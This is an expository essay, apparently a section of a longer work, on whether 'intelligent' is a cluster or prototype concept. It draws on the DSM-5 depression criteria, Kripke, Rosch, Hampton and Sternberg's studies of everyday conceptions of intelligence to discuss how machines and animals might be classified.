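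Even the one symptom Anna and Ben share may take opposite forms. If it is disturbed sleep, Anna may lie awake while Ben sleeps twelve hours a day. When Fried and Nesse counted such opposites separately, they found roughly 1,000 combinations of symptoms, some with no symptom in common. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues put the number as high as 10,377 if every compound symptom is split. So a diagnosis conveys little about which symptoms a patient has. Similarly, someone who hears only that a thing has passed a long, permissive test for intelligence will not know whether it can learn, talk or plan.

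Adding more criteria does not necessarily make a group more uniform. The manual lets clinicians use further lists, each with its own threshold, to identify groups of patients who are supposed to be more alike, such as those with melancholic depression. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues tested this assumption on 2,496 patients who met the rule for depression. The 1,053 with melancholic depression had 646 different combinations of symptoms, and the researchers found no evidence that they were more alike than the rest.

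The rule also discards information about severity. *DSM-5 Criteria and Depression Severity* (2018) explains that clinicians score each symptom as 0 or 1 and add up the scores. A patient with four severe symptoms, including a wish to die, therefore does not qualify, while a patient with five moderate ones may. A sensible doctor would treat the first patient anyway, so the diagnosis cannot be the only basis for a decision. Adding the scores also assumes that the symptoms measure a single thing, but the same paper cites research in which a model with two dimensions fitted them better.

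Psychiatrists accept these drawbacks because they need to choose patients for trials, compare results and plan treatment, and because a professional body can set one list of criteria for everyone, which no one has the authority to do for the word "intelligent".

### A classical definition in disguise

The depression rule can be written out in full as a list of 105 sets of five symptoms. A person meets it if they have symptoms 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or symptoms 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and so on. Anyone who qualifies with more than five symptoms already has at least one of these sets. This long "or" of "ands" is both necessary and sufficient for meeting the rule, so the cluster account may seem to have been a definition all along.

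Longworth and Scarantino accept that a list of sets of conditions joined by "or" is a definition, but deny that it is a classical one, because a thing must meet at least one of the sets but need not meet any particular one. They allow one or two properties to be necessary, as long as there are still at least two ways to qualify and neither implies the other. This seems right, and it narrows what the cluster account claims. Someone who uses the account gives up looking for one set of conditions that every intelligent thing meets, but may still be able to state exactly what qualifies.

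If the weights or the threshold are vague, nobody can list every sufficient set of criteria, because for some sets it is indeterminate whether they are enough. Longworth and Scarantino include this indeterminacy in their account and describe a concept with blurred edges. Wittgenstein complained that joining features with "or" is playing with words. His complaint is stronger against a family that keeps acquiring new features than against a fixed list like the manual's.

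An "or" of "ands" also explains why so many failed definitions seemed attractive. Longworth and Scarantino suggest that each classical definition of art presents some of the properties that matter as if they were all of them. The experts of 1921 may have done the same with intelligence. Colvin chose learning and Terman chose abstract thinking, and most people would include both among the criteria for intelligence.

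However, Longworth and Scarantino exclude alternatives joined by "or" if they presuppose the concept being explained. Something is male if it is a bachelor, a husband, a father or an uncle, but this does not explain what being male is, since one has to be male to be any of them. "Gives intelligent answers" is a bad criterion of intelligence for the same reason.

### Criteria that are irrelevant, overlapping or vague

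Gaut's four conditions allow irrelevant criteria, as Aaron Meskin pointed out in 2007. If we add "made on a Thursday" to the ten properties of art, all eleven together are still sufficient, none is necessary, and every work of art still has at least one, so being made on a Thursday counts towards being art. The solution, which Meskin suggested and Longworth and Scarantino developed, is to require every criterion to belong to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient without it.

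A criterion can have a positive weight and still never change a result. Suppose three criteria are worth 3 points each, a fourth is worth 1, and the threshold is 6. The first three can total 0, 3, 6 or 9, so the fourth criterion's point never lifts a failing total to 6. Anyone who draws up a list can check for such criteria by removing each one in turn and seeing whether any result changes.

Another problem is that overlapping criteria can count the same ability more than once. Suppose a list has three criteria of equal weight, reasoning, learning and dealing with people, and a thing must meet more than half of them. A program that proves theorems but can't learn or deal with people meets only one and fails. If someone then replaces "reasoning" with "draws conclusions", "solves problems" and "plans", the program meets three of the five criteria and passes, although it hasn't changed.

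The obvious remedy is to divide the original weight among the three new criteria, so each counts for a third of a point. This works when the criteria overlap in meaning, as these do, since it is hard to plan without drawing conclusions. The remedy is less clear when two criteria have distinct meanings but usually occur together. Insomnia and fatigue are different symptoms, but a person who cannot sleep will probably be tired, and the depression rule counts both. *Mental Illness Diagnostic Criteria Can Be Simplified With Higher Symptom Prevalence* (2025), a simulation study, found that low mood and loss of interest were enough to reproduce the diagnosis perfectly under some assumptions about how common the symptoms were and how strongly they correlated. The simulated patients may not resemble real ones, but the result shows that a criterion's weight in a rule can differ greatly from its influence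 in practice.

Reasoning and learning, which tend to go together in people, may come apart in a program, and then counting both adds real information. Merging the two because they correlate in people would hide the very difference that makes the program hard to classify. (Adding up points is also only one way to combine criteria, and averages and other formulas treat such uneven abilities differently.)

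A critic may also complain that "reasoning" and "learning" are as vague as "intelligent", so the list only moves the vagueness elsewhere. The depression rule has the same weakness. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues used data from patients who had all entered a treatment trial after a checklist showed that they had major depression. The researchers applied a different rating scale and counted a symptom as present if it scored at least 2 out of 3. Although the rule for combining symptoms was much the same, only 2,496 of the 3,717 patients with complete ratings still met it after this change in how each symptom was judged.

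A vague criterion does no harm when the result doesn't depend on it. People may disagree about whether a crow plans, but with the weights in the table it scores 6 for learning and solving new problems, so it passes either way. Breaking a dispute into parts can also make it easier to investigate. Researchers can design an experiment on whether crows keep tools for later use, but it is hard to think of one that would directly test whether crows are intelligent. The critic is right about cases close to the threshold, where a small change in what counts as learning may change the result.

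### Stretching the list

A more serious worry is that people can adjust a list to fit any verdict. Gaut mainly wanted to defend the form of his account, and he was ready to add or remove properties if clear counterexamples appeared. According to Fokt, no great theory guides the choice of properties, and they are just the ones that already count towards being art in ordinary judgment. Someone determined to deny that language models are intelligent can therefore add "has a body" to a list of criteria for intelligence, and an enthusiast can add "writes fluently".

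Even experts with a practical purpose choose very different lists of criteria. *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems* (2020) describes a comparison of the seven most commonly used scales for measuring depression. Together the scales covered 52 symptoms, while the DSM-5 has nine. Only 12% of the symptoms appeared in all seven scales, and 40% appeared in just one.

The best defence against rigging the criteria is to fix the list, weights and threshold on clear cases before scoring the disputed one. The rule can then give an unwelcome answer, and anyone who changes it in response must apply the change to every other case. If "handles objects with its own body" becomes compulsory in order to exclude language models, it also excludes a completely paralysed physicist, which hardly anyone will accept. This method rules out many lists invented to win an argument, but several may remain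 that agree about every clear case and still disagree about a new one.

*Cluster Concepts* (2010), a post on a philosophy blog, raises a different objection by calling lists of this kind diagnostic definitions, which help people recognise a thing but need not tell them what it is. A rash and a fever may help a doctor recognise measles, but measles is an infection with a particular virus. Longworth and Scarantino reply that the properties they list for art are meant to make something art, not just indicate that it is art. The same reply could be made for intelligence if learning and reasoning are parts of it, but not if they are symptoms of something else. How far Kripke's objections apply depends on the same question.

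### Which of Kripke's objections carry over

Kripke's first objection to the theory of names is that Aristotle might have gone into some other line of work and done none of the things for which he is famous. He would still have been Aristotle, so it cannot be a necessary truth that he did at least some of them. Zvolenszky replies that Searle used "necessary" differently, to mean following from the rules of language, and points out that Searle replaced the word with "analytic" when he reused the passage in 1969. Whoever is right about Searle, the objection does not carry over to "intelligent", because whether that word applies to someone depends on what he is like. If Aristotle had suffered severe brain damage at birth and had never been able to learn, reason or plan, he would still have been Aristotle, but he would not have been intelligent.

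Kripke also objects that a name can refer to someone who fits hardly any of the descriptions associated with it. Biblical scholars, he says, generally hold that Jonah was a real prophet, although they think that almost everything the Bible relates of him is false. People do not treat "intelligent" like this. In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that he was responding to small, unintended movements by his questioners. Once people stopped believing that Hans could do arithmetic, they stopped praising his intelligence. Another of Kripke's objections is that a speaker's beliefs may fail to single out one person, but this is no problem for an adjective, which is supposed to apply to many things.

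Kripke also denied that some general words, such as "gold" and "tiger", are cluster concepts, though the matter is less clear here. Iron pyrites looks like gold but is a different substance. An animal that looked exactly like a tiger but turned out to be a reptile would not be a tiger. Explorers might also have been wrong about real tigers' stripes, diet and four legs. Having most of the familiar properties is thus neither necessary nor sufficient, because people use these words for a kind of thing whose inner nature they may not know.

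If "intelligent" worked like "gold", a language model could meet every criterion on the list and still not be intelligent, just as fool's gold looks like gold but isn't. Kripke suggested that "foolish", like "fat" and "yellow", may express a property and so differ from words such as "tiger". "Intelligent" looks like the same sort of word as "foolish". This is only a suggestion, however, and Kripke also thought that his view of words like "tiger" might extend to some adjectives for natural phenomena, such as "hot". Anyone who applies that view to "intelligent" also has to answer the objection to Mandelbaum that the word's present meaning does not commit speakers to following a hidden process.

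One difficulty with the theory of names applies equally to "intelligent". Kripke remarked that a theory with unequal weights has to specify them. Zvolenszky describes two related objections that philosophers often raise: there is no principled way to choose which descriptions go on the list, and if each speaker has a different list, the name will mean something different for each of them. Zvolenszky answers that the truth of a statement about Aristotle depends only on the man himself, however differently a historian and a schoolchild identify him. No single object plays this role for "intelligent". If one person gives most weight to learning and another to reasoning, they may agree about Aristotle and the crow, because both score well under either weighting, but disagree about a chess program without either being mistaken about the program.

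## Measuring likeness to a typical example: prototype theory

Philosophers who defend cluster concepts have no agreed way to choose the weights. Psychologists who study prototypes derive the weights from the things people already put in a category. Their theory also has a different aim from Searle's or Gaut's. It tries to explain how people mentally decide that something is a bird, a weapon or a piece of furniture, so experiments can count against it.

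### How the comparison works

The psychologist James Hampton has worked on the theory since the 1970s. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (1998), he describes how people decide whether something belongs to a category. A person stores a summary of the attributes of an average or ideal member, then judges how similar a new thing is to that summary. The similarity depends on how many of the attributes the thing has and how much weight each one carries. If it passes a threshold, the person counts the thing as a member.

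Smith and Medin (1981) point out that the summary need not correspond to any possible individual. A prototype of an apple can include the information that apples are red, green or yellow, though an apple with all three colours would be odd. The attributes can include what a thing is for and where it comes from, as well as how it looks.

The weights below are only illustrative.

| Attribute | Weight | Robin | Penguin | Bat |
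|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has feathers | 4 | yes | yes | no |
| Has a beak | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Lays eggs | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Flies | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Is small | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Sings | 1 | yes | no | no |
| **Similarity** | **10** | **10** | **7** | **2** |

With a threshold of 5, the robin and the penguin are birds and the bat is not. The arithmetic is the same as for a weighted list of criteria. But a cluster theorist uses the score only to decide membership, while a prototype theorist also uses it to predict typicality, which is how good an example of the category something is. People recognise typical members faster, learn them sooner and remember them better.

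### Getting the weights from the members

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested whether Wittgenstein's idea holds for everyday categories. They picked 20 items each for furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing, from obvious members to doubtful ones. The vehicles ranged from a car to an elevator, and the weapons from a gun to a screwdriver. They gave 400 psychology students six items each, one from every category, and a minute and a half per item to list its attributes, so 20 students described each item. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false. They also added an attribute to an item if students had listed it for another item in the category and it was obviously true of this one too.

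The weight of an attribute was the number of items in the category that had it, and an item's family-resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights. If 15 of the 20 vehicles had wheels, for example, "has wheels" would add 15 points to the score of each, while an attribute that only the raft had would add 1 point to the raft's score. Rosch and Mervis compared these scores with earlier ratings, in which people had judged on a seven-point scale how well each item fitted their idea of the category. The two rankings were very similar, with correlations ranging from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlations hardly changed when Rosch and Mervis used the logarithms of the weights, which makes the difference between one item and two count for much more than the difference between 18 and 19.

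Four of the six categories had only one attribute that belonged to all 20 items, and the other two had none. Some of these shared attributes, like "you eat it" for fruit, were also true of many things outside the category. The five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. For fruit, the numbers were 16 and none. This may explain why the students, when they heard the results, still felt sure that the members of each category had many things in common, although they could not name one without exceptions. They were probably thinking of the most typical examples. People who try to define intelligence may make the same mistake if they think of a physicist, a chess champion and a brilliant lawyer, who have a great deal in common, and overlook less typical cases such as the octopus.

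These are correlations, and the students had known the words for years, so typicality might have shaped the attributes they thought of. Rosch and Mervis therefore also invented categories of letter strings. Strings that overlapped more with the rest of their category were easier to learn, and people recognised them faster and rated them as more typical.

Anyone who applied the method to intelligence would first have to choose the 20 items. If most of them were people, "has eyes" would get nearly the full 20 points. Rosch and Mervis discuss a measure that helps with this, cue validity, which is the number of category members that have an attribute divided by the number of things in all the relevant categories that have it. Suppose that 20 intelligent things and 20 unintelligent ones all have eyes, while 18 of the intelligent things and 2 of the others can solve new problems. Having eyes then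 has a cue validity of 20/40, or 0.5, so it doesn't help distinguish the two groups. Solving new problems has a cue validity of 18/20, or 0.9. Cue validity can be used to filter out attributes that are common but uninformative, but it can't settle a dispute about which things belonged among the 20 intelligent ones.

### People who disagree with themselves

If people compare things with a prototype and have no exact threshold, they should hesitate over things only moderately similar to it. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students in two sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. Another 24 students rated how typical the items were. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers both times. They disagreed about items of middling typicality, such as bookends, and often contradicted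 their earlier answers. Hampton's 2006 review, *Concepts as Prototypes*, reports that the students changed their minds about such items as much as 25% of the time.

Ignorance explains only a little of this. Some students may not have known that a euglena is a single-celled organism, but they also hesitated over whether a woman is an animal. Hampton and Passanisi found that people agree with their own earlier typicality ratings more than with other people's, so the variation is not all random. Individuals seem to have somewhat different prototypes, which they apply with some inconsistency.

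Hampton and his student Bayo Aina found that people were about as consistent in judging what is definitely in a category as in judging what is simply in it. One group answered yes or no, and another chose between "definitely yes", "possibly" and "definitely no". Both groups repeated the task a week later. With two options, 83% of the answers stayed the same. With three, 73% did, but more options also give people more ways to change their minds. When Hampton looked only at the line between "definitely yes" and everything else, 84% of the answers stayed on the same side, practically the same as for plain yes and no. All but one of the 28 participants switched at least once between "definitely yes" and "definitely no". Adding the word "clearly" to a question about whether a machine is intelligent may therefore not make the answers any more stable.

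### A threshold that moves

Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, explains these results with his threshold model. Typicality rises steadily with similarity to the prototype. Membership also depends on similarity, but it stays at 0 while similarity is low, rises through a middle range, and then stays at 1. It rises gradually because people don't always put the threshold for membership in the same place. An item's degree of membership can then be understood as the chance that the threshold lies below its similarity score.

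Suppose the threshold always falls somewhere between a low value *L* and a high value *H*, and is more likely to be near the middle than near either end. One of the curves Hampton proposes gives the degree of membership *M* of an item with similarity *S* as follows:

- *M* = 0 if *S* is below *L*
- *M* = 2[(*S* − *L*)/(*H* − *L*)]² if *S* is between *L* and the midpoint
- *M* = 1 − 2[(*H* − *S*)/(*H* − *L*)]² if *S* is between the midpoint and *H*
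- *M* = 1 if *S* is above *H*

Suppose we score things out of 100 for similarity to a typical intelligent being, and membership in the category rises from 0 at a score of 40 to 1 at a score of 80. An adult who scores 95 and a crow that scores 85 both have a membership of 1, although the adult is more typical. An octopus that scores 70 has a membership of 1 − 2(10/40)², or 0.875, so about seven judgments in eight would count it as intelligent. A chess program that scores 50 has a membership of 2(10/40)², or 0.125, so one judgment in eight would count it as intelligent. A thermostat that scores 10 and a pebble that scores 1 both have a membership of 0, although the thermostat is slightly more like an intelligent being.

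If 60% of people say that chess is a sport, each person may be undecided and lean slightly towards yes, or 60% may firmly believe it and 40% firmly deny it. McCloskey and Glucksberg's second session suggests a mixture of the two. The researchers who told Højer and colleagues whether language models were intelligent answered only once, so nobody knows how many would have changed their answer a month later.

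The model fits everyday categories well, though not perfectly. Hampton reanalysed 482 of McCloskey and Glucksberg's items in 17 categories and found a correlation of 0.89 between an item's average typicality and the share of people who called it a member. Obvious members and non-members make a high correlation easier to get, so he also tested the model on the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of people had accepted as members. The correlation between its predictions and people's answers was still 0.85. But the model's predictions were far off for 36 of the 482 items. People called whales, porpoises and seals fish less often than their typicality predicted, and called tomatoes and olives fruit more often.

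### Untypical but fully a member

Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued in 1997 that typicality and membership must come from different mental processes. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but both are completely birds, so the two measures can't be the same. Hampton agrees that the measures are different but denies that they need to come from different processes. A teacher can use one set of exam marks both to grade students and to decide who passes, and two students can both pass outright even though one has far better marks.

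So a thing can be very unlike the typical intelligent being and still be fully intelligent. A language model may not think the way people do, and an octopus has most of its nerve cells in its arms. These differences are reasons to call them untypical intelligences, but not yet reasons to deny that they are intelligent, just as being unable to fly is no reason to deny that a penguin is a bird. On Hampton's model, however, each further difference from the prototype makes people less likely to count something near the threshold as a member. Someone who wants to dismiss a difference as merely a matter of typicality therefore has to show that the thing is well above the threshold despite it.

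The comparison with penguins also has a weakness, because nobody has a science of intelligence that could overrule appearances as biology can. Biologists can show from anatomy and ancestry that penguins are birds, whatever they look like. People partly defer to this kind of knowledge, which helps explain why whales were off the curve. Whales look like fish, and this raised their typicality more than it raised their membership. Typicality ratings alone would not show whether a fluent program is like the whale, which on the surface strongly resembles something it is not, or like the penguin, which is a bird despite being an atypical one.

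The psychologist Lance Rips argued in 1989 that membership can depend on something other than similarity. He described a birdlike creature that hazardous chemicals turned into something like an insect. People judged it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. Hampton criticises details of the study, such as asking the same people for all the judgments at once, but he accepts that strange cases like this may break the usual link between typicality and membership. In his own study, however, most people went by an animal's appearance and behaviour rather than its parentage. He told them that after a special diet, the offspring of two zebras looked and behaved just like a horse, and only a third said it was really a zebra.

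### Averages and ideals

A typical example may be an average one or an ideal one. Lawrence Barsalou found in 1985 that typicality ratings depend on how much a thing resembles other members of its category, how often people come across it as a member, and how well it serves the category's purpose. A more effective weapon, for instance, is a better example of a weapon. Hampton also cites work by Medin and Atran which found that people who are not students rely much more on ideals than on resemblance. Some concepts are almost entirely about an ideal. The more aggressive and hateful someone is, for example, the better an example of a bully they are.

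The choice of prototype can reverse a judgment about intelligence. Suppose people are scored from 0 to 10 on reasoning and on memory. The average person scores 5 on both, a gifted student 9 on both, and a struggling student 1 on both. If the prototype is the average person, both students are equally untypical, because each is 8 points away in total. If the prototype is an ideal mind that scores 10 on both, the gifted student is 2 points away and the struggling student is 18. A program that scored 10 on both would match the ideal exactly but would be further from the average than either student. With an average prototype, a machine that already scored above average on both would become a worse example of intelligence each time it improved.

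An average prototype is still useful for drawing conclusions about intelligent people in general. In *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?*, Rein, Goldwater and Markman asked people how strongly a fact about one member of a category supported a conclusion about the whole category. Facts about average members gave stronger support than facts about ideal members, even in categories where people rated the ideal member as more typical. An ordinary competent adult is therefore a better guide than Einstein to what intelligent people are generally like, although judging how intelligent a person is still requires the ideal.

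### Better and worse odd numbers

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, raised a simple and damaging objection to much of the early evidence. They repeated Rosch's rating experiment with familiar categories such as fruit and vehicles, and added four with exact definitions: odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure. People gave graded ratings to all of them. In studies of this kind, adults will say that 400 is a better even number than 798. People were also quicker to confirm that good examples belonged to a category, whether or not it had a definition. In a third experiment, people who were asked directly said that being an odd number is not a matter of degree, but they still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

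Graded typicality is therefore no evidence that a concept lacks a definition. Hampton (2024) concedes this in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, and adds that some examples of a crime are more typical than others even when a statute defines the crime exactly. Even if a survey found that people rate Marie Curie a better example of intelligence than a crow, "intelligent" might still have necessary and sufficient conditions.

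Better evidence comes from whether people disagree about membership and change their minds. Nobody who understands the words hesitates over whether 798 is even, but people who know exactly what bookends are hesitate over whether they are furniture. "Intelligent" appears to be more like "furniture". Disagreement over whether language models are intelligent is weak evidence for this by itself, because people also disagree about what the models can do. A cleaner test would be to give people a complete description of some simple animal or program, ask whether it is intelligent, and ask again a few weeks later.

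Armstrong and colleagues suggested that a concept may have a core that determines membership and a separate procedure for recognising members quickly. White hair and a rocking chair help people recognise a grandmother, but she is one because she is the mother of a parent. If intelligence has such a core, articulate speech might only help people recognise intelligence. But while anyone can state the core of "grandmother", nobody has stated one for "intelligent" that has no counterexamples.

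### Pet fish and intelligent machines

A goldfish is an excellent example of a pet fish. But it is a poor example of a pet, since typical pets are warm and affectionate, and not a very good example of a fish, since typical fish live in rivers and seas. In 1981 Osherson and Smith used cases like this to argue against an early version of prototype theory, which borrowed from fuzzy logic the rule that a thing belongs to "A and B" only as much as it belongs to whichever of the two it fits less well. If a goldfish scores 0.5 as a pet and 0.7 as a fish, the rule gives it no more than 0.5 as a pet fish, which is clearly too low.

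The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argue more generally, in *The Red Herring and the Pet Fish* (1996), that concepts cannot be prototypes. People can understand endless new phrases, and the usual explanation is that the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its words and how they are put together. Concepts must combine in this way too, and Fodor and Lepore argue that prototypes do not. Fodor did not deny that people have a prototype of a fish in their heads, only that the prototype is what "fish" means.

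Hampton has two main replies. The first is that prototypes do combine, though not by the fuzzy-logic rule. On this account, people pool the attributes of pets and of fish, then remove the ones that clash. Pet fish have owners and need feeding, but they are not cuddly and people don't eat them. A goldfish can fit the resulting prototype better than it fits the prototype for either pets or fish.

His other reply is that people often don't combine concepts logically anyway. When he asked whether a lift is a vehicle, 54% agreed, but 82% of another group agreed that it is a machine that is also a vehicle. Half of the people he asked said that a mushroom is either a fruit or a vegetable, though only 10% called it a vegetable and nobody called it a fruit. Hampton and Martin Jönsson also found that people think "All jungle ravens are black" is less likely to be true than "All ravens are black", although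 the second sentence implies the first. These are the mistakes we would expect if people combine prototypes.

The replies work well as psychology but are less convincing about meaning. Pooling and removing attributes will not produce the fact that pet fish live in bowls, which people learn from seeing pet fish. Fodor can also say that the lift experiment only shows people reasoning badly with concepts that are themselves logical. Hampton accepts that people can reason logically when they fix the meanings of their words in advance, but he suspects that this is a late cultural achievement and not how they ordinarily think.

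The same thing can happen with "intelligent machine". A typical machine does one job over and over, and a typical intelligent being is a person. A program that plans deliveries for a supermarket may be a poor example of both but a very good example of an intelligent machine, so a high rating as an intelligent machine does not show that people would rate it highly as an intelligent being. If people treat the phrase as they treated "a machine that is also a vehicle", some will agree that a program is an intelligent machine and then deny that it is intelligent. A survey could therefore get quite different percentages depending on whether it asked if the program is "an intelligent machine" or "intelligent". Similarly, people may accept that all intelligent things can learn but feel less sure that all intelligent machines can.

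Not everyone who talks like this is being illogical. Hampton points out that people judge size relative to the kind of thing in question, so a big ant is still smaller than a small elephant. "Intelligent machine" can likewise mean "intelligent for a machine". A washing machine that weighs its load and adjusts the water may be an "intelligent machine" in that sense, and its owner can consistently add that it isn't intelligent. But anyone who concludes that a machine is intelligent in the same sense as a person has to say so explicitly and judge it by the same standard.

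### What psychologists make of the theory now

Rosch was more cautious than many of her followers. In 1978 she warned that typicality effects do not show that people store prototypes, and she doubted that people do. According to one rival theory, people compare new things with particular examples they remember, without forming any summary. This theory predicts most of the same results, including the hesitation over bookends. According to another, a concept is part of a person's explanation of how things work, so the connections between attributes matter. For instance, a recording of a brilliant lecture contains intelligent sentences, but nothing in the machine that plays it worked them out. A prototype can include such connections too, but this makes the theories harder to tell apart.

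No single theory of concepts is generally accepted. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, conclude that concepts either have several types of structure or are simple symbols linked to various structures. Machery, in his *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, says the study of concepts is "in an odd state of disarray", and he has proposed that psychologists give up the notion of a concept. Hampton thinks that goes too far. He now holds that prototypes account for many everyday words, that scientists and lawmakers often work with definitions, and that one word can have both a loose everyday meaning and a strict technical one. The technical meaning of "planet" changed in 2006, when astronomers voted to reclassify Pluto, but people who had never read the new definition could go on using the word as before. If "intelligent" also has both kinds of meaning, a psychologist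 using a definition and a neighbour using a prototype may disagree about whether a program is intelligent because they mean different things by the word.

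## Choosing the criteria: what people and researchers call intelligent

The cognitive psychologist Ulric Neisser applied prototype theory to intelligence in a 1979 paper called "The Concept of Intelligence". He argued that people decide how intelligent someone is by comparing that person with an imagined intelligent person, who has traits such as fluent speech, logical thinking and common sense. A talkative barrister and a silent mathematician can both be intelligent and have few traits in common, because they resemble this prototype in different ways.

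Neisser concluded that intelligence is a resemblance between a real person and a prototypical one, rather than a quality inside the person. Men who look like Napoleon have no special quality in common, and nobody could discover the likeness by examining one of them without knowing what Napoleon looked like. Neisser thought that, similarly, no single mental process defines intelligence. Tests can measure part of the resemblance, but he doubted that they could measure all of it, because a trait like common sense is hard to observe in a test room.

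If he was right, the obvious way to find the criteria for intelligence is to ask people to describe their prototype.

### Asking people to describe an intelligent person

*People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980) reports three experiments, which Sternberg and three colleagues published in a journal the following year. The researchers asked people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains to list behaviours typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. Experts and members of the public then rated how characteristic each behaviour was of an ideally intelligent person and how important it was in defining the concept.

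The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. The public's ratings fell into three groups:

- practical problem solving, such as reasoning logically and seeing all aspects of a problem
- verbal ability, such as speaking clearly and conversing well
- social competence, such as admitting mistakes and accepting others for what they are

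The experts' ratings fell into similar groups. Members of the public also described their own behaviour and took an IQ test. The more closely their descriptions matched the ideal, the better they tended to do on the test. The correlation was 0.52, which means the two measures shared about 27% of their variation. The everyday prototype therefore overlaps with what IQ tests measure, but it also includes social competence, which most of the tests leave out.

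This list is less suited to judging crows and computers, because people who describe an intelligent person mention what distinguishes that person from other people. They have no reason to mention recognising a face or finding the way home, because nearly everyone can do these things. A robot that did badly at both might still score well on the list. A crow would get no credit for doing both well, and would lose points because it can't hold a conversation.

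### Professors, self-ratings and letters of recommendation

Sternberg (1985), in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, extended the work to four professions. He asked professors of art, business, philosophy and physics to list what an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person in their field does. Only 17% replied, but the answers from those 97 people overlapped so much that he thought the lists were adequate. He asked 17 New Haven residents who had answered a newspaper advertisement the same question about people in general. He then sent the behaviours listed by at least two people to 200 professors in each field to rate from 1 to 9, and gave the general list to another group of residents. The table shows the results for intelligence. "Reliability" measures how closely the average ratings from one half of a group matched those from the other half.

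| Group | Raters | Return rate | Reliability | What the group stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art professors | 65 | 32.5% | 0.84 | using knowledge to weigh alternatives and see analogies |
| Business professors | 70 | 35% | 0.88 | thinking logically, finding the essentials, following arguments |
| Philosophy professors | 65 | 32.5% | 0.94 | following complex arguments, finding subtle mistakes and counterexamples |
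| Physics professors | 85 | 42.5% | 0.92 | precise mathematical thinking, grasping laws of nature quickly |
| Residents | 30 | not given | 0.93 | no specialised emphasis |

The professors in each field stressed the kind of thinking their work requires. Sternberg had asked them about intelligence in their own field, so their answers don't necessarily show vanity. A physicist might have answered differently about intelligent philosophers.

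He took the high reliabilities to show considerable agreement within each group. But they describe group averages, in which individual differences largely cancel out. If *r* is the typical correlation between two raters, the reliability *R* of the average of *n* raters is given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

*R* = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If 0.93 is the reliability of the average rating across all 30 residents, the typical correlation between two residents was only about 0.3. For the art professors it was below 0.1. Some of this disagreement was over fine differences, since people had already listed all the behaviours as describing an intelligent, creative or wise person. Still, a stable average does not show that any two people share the same prototype.

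Next, 30 adults from the New Haven area rated themselves on the behaviours and took four tests. Sternberg measured each person's likeness to the ideal by correlating their self-ratings with the ratings of the ideal person. This likeness correlated 0.48 with a nonverbal intelligence test, 0.54 with a test of finding simple shapes hidden in complex ones, and 0.43 with a test of social insight. It had practically no correlation (−0.06) with a second test of social intelligence. The sample was small, so the margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.48 correlation runs from about 0.15 to 0.72.

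Measuring likeness by correlation also has a drawback for anyone who wants to reuse the method, because correlation ignores the overall level of the scores. Suppose the ideal person scores 9, 7 and 5 on three behaviours. Someone who scores 5, 3 and 1 gets a perfect correlation of 1, because their scores follow the same pattern. Someone who scores 7, 8 and 9 gets −1, the lowest possible, despite scoring far higher overall than the person with 5, 3 and 1. A judge who cares how well a thing reasons, and not just whether it reasons better than it talks, needs a measure that includes the level.

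In the last experiment, 40 adults read 54 short letters of recommendation for imaginary people and rated how intelligent each person was. Gerald, for example, had good problem-solving ability and could grasp complex situations, while Doris thought quickly and was totally absorbed in study. Sternberg predicted each rating by averaging the earlier ratings of the behaviours in the letter. If a letter mentioned behaviours rated 8, 8, 7 and 7, the average would be 7.5, and adding a fifth behaviour rated 5 would lower it to 7. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.89. People therefore seem to use their prototypes when they judge others, at least when they have only a short list of behaviours.

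The experiment also showed that people see intelligence and wisdom as closely related. Ratings of how characteristic the behaviours were of a wise person predicted the judgments of intelligence almost as well. When residents had rated the behaviours themselves, their average ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.75 with those for wisdom, compared with 0.33 for creativity. A list of criteria built from everyday judgments will therefore probably include some that apply equally to wisdom.

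The ratings were practically the same whether a letter had a man's name or a woman's. But gender mattered when people had to think of their own example. Räty and Snellman (1992), in *Does Gender Make Any Difference?*, asked 152 adults in the Finnish town of Joensuu to describe an intelligent person they knew. Of the men, 69% chose a man, as did 57% of the women. Problem solving was the most prominent quality in the descriptions of intelligent men. In those of intelligent women, assertive and cooperative social skills were about as prominent as problem solving. Another group described an intelligent child, and the most prominent quality for both boys and girls was doing well at school. So even people from the same town use criteria that depend partly on whom they have in mind.

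### Can people be wrong about intelligence?

Sternberg thought his results supported Neisser's account of everyday judgment. But he also noted that there are many prototypes of intelligence, which differ between cultures and professions, and between academic and everyday intelligence. This counts against treating the prototype as an account of intelligence itself, because if being intelligent means resembling a prototype, the same person may be intelligent by one and not by another.

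He also argues that what people mean by a word may differ from what the thing is. Their idea of intelligence may be wrong, leave something out or include too much. A description of people's ideas is accurate if it matches what they think, whereas a scientific theory of intelligence has to account for how people perform. If most people believed that intelligent people had large heads, an accurate description of their prototype would include a large head, but a good theory of intelligence would not.

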